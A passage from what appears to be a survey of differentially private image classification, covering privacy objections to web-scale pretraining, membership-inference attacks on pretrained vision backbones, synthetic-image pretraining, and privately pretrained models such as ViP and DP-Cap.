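Tramèr and colleagues object to treating everything on the web as free of privacy concerns. People post photographs for a particular audience or appear in photographs that others post, and some images go online by mistake, such as the live feeds of badly secured surveillance cameras.

The standard image collections contain plenty of sensitive material. ImageNet includes pictures of children and of nudity. Ars Technica reported in 2022 that an artist had found photographs from her medical file in LAION-5B. The dataset's creators took it offline because it had indexed child sexual abuse material. Taking a dataset offline doesn't withdraw the backbones already trained on it. OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14, which Mokhtari and colleagues recommend as a standard backbone, was trained on the English-language part of LAION-5B.

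Tiny Images, the collection of 80 million web images that supplied CIFAR-10, has also been withdrawn. Tramèr and colleagues say this was on privacy grounds, but the reason they give is that the collection contained offensive and derogatory images. The withdrawal is therefore stronger evidence that nobody had checked the images than that the collection violated anyone's privacy.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on a published image can add to the harm done by whoever published it, which a defender of public pretraining might deny. They compare it to doxing, where someone gathers a person's scattered details and posts them in one place, which does harm even if every detail was already online. Their clearest example is the language model GPT-2, which can complete a real man's phone number because he once included it in a report to the government.

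The comparison fits an image classifier less well, because a classifier outputs only scores for a fixed list of classes and can't output somebody's photograph or address. Tramèr and colleagues also mention that a backbone could help someone find every online photograph of a person. Pretraining with differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, since the backbone could do it whether or not that person's photographs were in the pretraining set.

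The other answer is that the guarantee is precise, because ε applies to the private dataset and not to the pretraining images. Tramèr and colleagues accept this, but they worry that people will take "privacy-preserving" to cover everyone whose data went into the model. If such a model leaks someone's details, people may also lose trust in differential privacy where it does cover everyone, as in a census. They cite research showing that people already find the guarantee hard to understand, but the loss of trust is a prediction. Researchers could answer much of this objection by naming the dataset that ε covers and the one that has no protection.

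### What a backbone leaks

A generative model can reproduce a training image. Attacks on backbones mostly reveal only whether a given image was in the training set, but they can sometimes reveal more. *ViP* (Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which attackers who had partial information about a training image used a self-supervised backbone to learn sensitive information about it.

In *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked backbones pretrained with three successive versions of MoCo, a self-supervised method similar to SimCLR. Their attacker can't see the weights, but can submit an image and receive its features. An earlier attack submits several altered copies of an image and measures how similar their features are, which tends to differ between training images and other images. Sun and colleagues use only the length of the feature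 vector. To judge whether an image was used in training, they estimate how the lengths are distributed for training images and for other images, then check which distribution better fits the image's length.

The more advanced versions of MoCo produced better features and also leaked more about their training images. The versions differ in several ways, so this correlation does not show that better features cause more leakage. The attacker must also already know some of the training images, which is easy when they come from a public collection such as ImageNet.

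Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* that this leakage can survive private fine-tuning. They pretrained ResNet-34 networks on random halves of CIFAR-100, froze them and trained a new final layer on another task. Their attacker sees only the finished classifier's class probabilities, which still carry traces of the pretraining data. In one example with a different dataset, including a picture of a dugong in the pretraining set made the classifier more confident that the picture showed an elephant or a platypus, although the new task had no dugong class.

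To detect these traces, the attacker pretrains and fine-tunes 128 similar networks, about half with the image in question and half without it. A small classifier then learns from the networks' outputs to tell the two cases apart. The table shows how many pretraining images the attack identified when it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other images. The new task was CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into broader ones.

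| What the attacker can query | Pretraining images identified |
|---|---|
| The pretrained network itself | 15.6% |
| Classifier with a final layer trained without DP | 5.7% |
| Classifier with a final layer trained at ε = 1 | 3.2% |
| Classifier with a final layer trained at ε = 0.5 | 3.3% |

Halving ε made no real difference, since the noise protects only the images used to train the final layer. Abascal and colleagues also tested about 1,000 images that were in both the pretraining set and the private set. If differential privacy covered the whole process, an attacker who wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of other images could correctly identify at most

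$$e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$$

of the training images. At ε = 0.5 and $f$ = 0.1%, that is about 0.16%. The attack identified 2.5%, more than 15 times the limit. This is the failure described earlier for a patient whose photograph is in both sets, and the attack shows that it can happen in practice.

These experiments don't show how much a backbone pretrained on ImageNet or LAION leaks. The networks were trained for 100 passes over 25,000 images, which encourages memorization, and few attackers could afford to pretrain 128 networks on hundreds of millions of images. The attack also gets weaker when more of the network is retrained. After full fine-tuning on pet photographs, it identified only 0.5% of the pretraining images.

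The harm also depends on the collection. LAION published its list of image links, so learning that a web photograph was in LAION reveals almost nothing new. Someone who has a patient's X-ray and finds that it was used in pretraining learns which hospital treated that patient. Someone who can only query a classifier whose backbone was pretrained on Google's JFT collection might also learn something, because neither the images nor the backbone is public.

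### Sending private images to a server

Tramèr and colleagues also object that relying on large models can reduce the privacy of the people who use them. The most accurate private ImageNet models had over 250 million weights and needed more than 100 billion operations per image. A high-end home computer could run them, but models were growing much faster than consumer hardware was improving. If a model is too large for users' own devices, they have to send their images to a company's server, and differential privacy doesn't limit what the company sees there. A smaller model could run locally, but it might reach the required accuracy only if its developers trained it without differential privacy, which would leave the people in the training data less protected.

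This objection is weaker for image classifiers than for language models. At two bytes per weight, the ConvNeXt-Small from the X-ray studies needs about 100 megabytes and DeiT-Base about 170, so either fits on a phone. Shrinking the backbone much further lowers accuracy. The 11-megabyte DeiT-Tiny was about ten points behind DeiT-Base on private CIFAR-10. The objection still applies to the largest backbones, such as ViT-Giant, which has nearly 2 billion weights.

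Tramèr and colleagues suggest distilling large models, which means training small models to imitate them. They note that interest in powerful small models has grown since they first made the argument. A data owner can fine-tune a large model privately and then distil it. If the small model learns only from the large model's outputs on public images, distillation is post-processing, so ε stays the same. Distilling on the private images would require additional noise.

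Distillation helps the model's users, but the people who supply the training data may still have to send their images to a server. Federated training with a small frozen backbone avoids that, as in the test described earlier on 50,000 users' photographs.

### Images from random processes

A backbone pretrained without real photographs can't leak any. In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang and colleagues generated pretraining images with an untrained StyleGAN, an image-generating network. Its random weights produce abstract shapes and textures. The researchers pretrained a Wide-ResNet on these images with a method much like SimCLR, then trained it privately using the two-stage method described earlier.

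These images cause no privacy loss because they don't depend on anyone's data. Tang and colleagues instead give the reason that they look so unlike natural images. But a generator trained on real photographs could also produce strange-looking images, and a backbone pretrained on those might encode information about the photographs.

The table compares their results with those of De and colleagues, who used a larger Wide-ResNet for the ImageNet row.

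| Starting weights | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | CIFAR-100, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 79.5% | 44.2% |
| Pretrained on synthetic images | 72.3% | 85.3% | 55.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 94.8% | 96.6% | 81.8% |

Pretraining on synthetic images provides about 40% of ImageNet's benefit on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, and a little under 30% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8. Part of the remaining benefit probably comes from knowledge of the classes themselves, since ImageNet contains every CIFAR-10 class. The CIFAR-100 results from random weights and synthetic pretraining might improve with tuning, because Tang and colleagues reused their CIFAR-10 settings.

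Yu and colleagues pretrained a ViT-Base on textures drawn by small graphics programs called shaders. Tang and colleagues trained only a final layer on this network for private ImageNet. An ordinary probe reached about 33% accuracy at ε = 8. Combining features from several layers and subtracting a privately estimated average raised this to 39.4%, about equal to the best result from random weights at the time. Yu and colleagues privately fine-tuned the network and reached 48.9% without pretraining on any public photographs, compared with the 44% that Dm and colleagues reached from random weights in 2026.

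The gain was smaller on medical images. On DermaMNIST, a set of small skin lesion images, synthetic pretraining raised validation accuracy from 69.0% to 71.8% at ε = 1. Around two thirds of the lesions belong to one class, so both figures are only slightly better than always guessing that class. On chest X-rays, as described earlier, synthetic pretraining did about as well as fixed wavelet filters.

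*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, lists random-process pretraining as an option when no large, relevant public dataset is available. In newer work, *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues made the images more varied by cutting shader images into irregular regions and mixing them. They froze the backbone trained on these images and classified each new image by finding the stored real images with the most similar features. The table shows their accuracy without differential privacy.

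| Pretraining images | ImageNet | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed shader images | 37.9% | 75.2% | 27.1% |
| Places | 47.3% | 59.5% | 19.1% |
| ImageNet | 68.9% | 83.4% | 55.2% |

Pretraining on shader images worked better than pretraining on real scene photographs for flowers and birds, perhaps because features for recognizing scenes don't help much in telling species apart. ImageNet pretraining still did best on all three tasks.

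The backbone reveals nothing about real people, but the stored images need protection. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that for more than 99% of the stored ImageNet images, removing that image alone changed no prediction on the test set, and they count those images as private. This isn't an (ε, δ) guarantee, because a different query could depend on one of those images. An attacker could also submit a suspected photograph and see whether the prediction matches its stored label. For an (ε, δ) guarantee, a data owner would have to add noise to the comparison between queries and stored images, or train a differentially private probe on the features instead.

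Useful pretraining data may not need to be images. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), a vision transformer that first trained on abstract, non-visual data gained 1.72 points on ImageNet with ordinary, non-private training. Tang and colleagues found that good starting weights helped much more under heavy noise, so the method may be worth testing with DP-SGD.

### Pretraining with differential privacy

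Another option is to keep the web images and add noise during pretraining too. This doesn't work with most self-supervised methods, because each image's loss depends on the other images in the batch. SimCLR, for example, compares each image with the others. DP-SGD rules out batch normalization for the same reason.

Yu and colleagues used a masked autoencoder instead. It hides 75% of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct them, so each image has its own loss and gradient. Their model, ViP, is a ViT-Base trained this way, first without noise on synthetic textures and then with DP-SGD on 233 million web images from LAION at ε = 8.

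Reconstructing images pixel by pixel uses some of the privacy budget on details that don't help classification. *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (Sander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a network, DP-Cap, to predict each image's caption, which mostly describes the main objects. DP-Cap could also be trained with batches of 1.3 million images, which cut the noise in each averaged gradient to almost a tenth of ViP's. It still needed to be pretrained on synthetic images first, as starting from random weights lowered ImageNet accuracy by more than 24 points.

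The table shows results for linear probes on frozen features. Both groups trained the probes without differential privacy, so the ε values apply only to the LAION images. The ViP figures are for the original model; Sander and colleagues retrained ViP on a deduplicated set and got 56.5% on ImageNet.

| Backbone | Pretraining images | ε for those images | ImageNet | Places-365 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
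| Synthetic start alone | Shader textures | none needed | 49.8% | 43.2% | 32.4% |
| ViP | LAION | 8 | 55.7% | 46.1% | 38.1% |
| DP-Cap, Base | LAION | 8 | 63.4% | 51.9% | 44.5% |
| Same captioning method without DP | LAION | no guarantee | 77.5% | 56.3% | 63.9% |
| SimCLR | ImageNet | no guarantee | 67.5% | 46.8% | 34.8% |

A larger DP-Cap with 407 million weights reached 65.8% on ImageNet. SimCLR has an advantage on ImageNet because it trained on ImageNet images. DP-Cap clearly beats SimCLR on scenes and on iNaturalist's plant and animal species, so a privately pretrained backbone can do better than an ordinary ImageNet one. But SimCLR dates from 2020, and the same captioning method without noise scores 14 points higher than DP-Cap on ImageNet and 19 points higher on iNaturalist. With only ten labelled images per ImageNet class, the gap grows to 26 points (31.8% against 57.9%), and data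 owners most need good features when their datasets are small.

When fine-tuned on ImageNet with differential privacy at ε = 8, ViP reached 50.3%, compared with 48.9% for the model pretrained only on synthetic images. Private pretraining on 233 million web images thus added 1.4 points. The gain might be larger on a smaller private dataset, because ImageNet has over a million images with which to adapt the features. Sander and colleagues tested DP-Cap only with non-private training on the final task.

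The guarantee is per image for ViP and per image-caption pair for DP-Cap, so it is weaker for someone with many photographs on the web. Even so, Abascal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a strong membership inference attack did no better than guessing against a network trained at ε = 8.

Few groups have the computing resources for this kind of pretraining. Training the largest DP-Cap model would have taken an estimated 61 days on 128 GPUs with a standard implementation, but faster clipping and lower-precision arithmetic cut this to 13 days. *Bodhi VLM* (March 2026) still cited ViP and DP-Cap, with their original scores, as its examples of image backbones pretrained with differential privacy.

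### Licensed images and consent

Pretraining could also use images that carry less privacy risk. Tramèr and colleagues suggest curated collections without sensitive content, or images whose owners have explicitly agreed to this use. They leave open whether such collections would help private training as much as web-scale ones. Consent has to be specific, because a user who agrees to "help improve this product" may expect the developer to see their photograph, but not that traces of it could reach everyone who uses the model.

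In 2021, Yuki Asano and colleagues released PASS, a collection of about 1.4 million openly licensed photographs that contain no people. They found that, with ordinary, non-private training, self-supervised backbones pretrained on PASS transferred to new tasks about as well as those pretrained on ImageNet. Leaving people out probably protects privacy more than the licence does, because the licence comes from the photographer and doesn't show that anyone in the picture agreed.

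Unlike PASS, a collection of X-rays can't leave people out. A hospital could instead start from weights pretrained on a collection like PASS, train them with DP-SGD on its own patients' X-rays, and share the resulting backbone with other hospitals. Berrada and colleagues lost only 1.6 AUC points on MIMIC-CXR at ε = 8 when they started from ImageNet-21K weights, so the shared backbone might keep much of the advantage of X-ray pretraining and also give the first hospital's patients a privacy guarantee. The X-ray studies described earlier did not try this.
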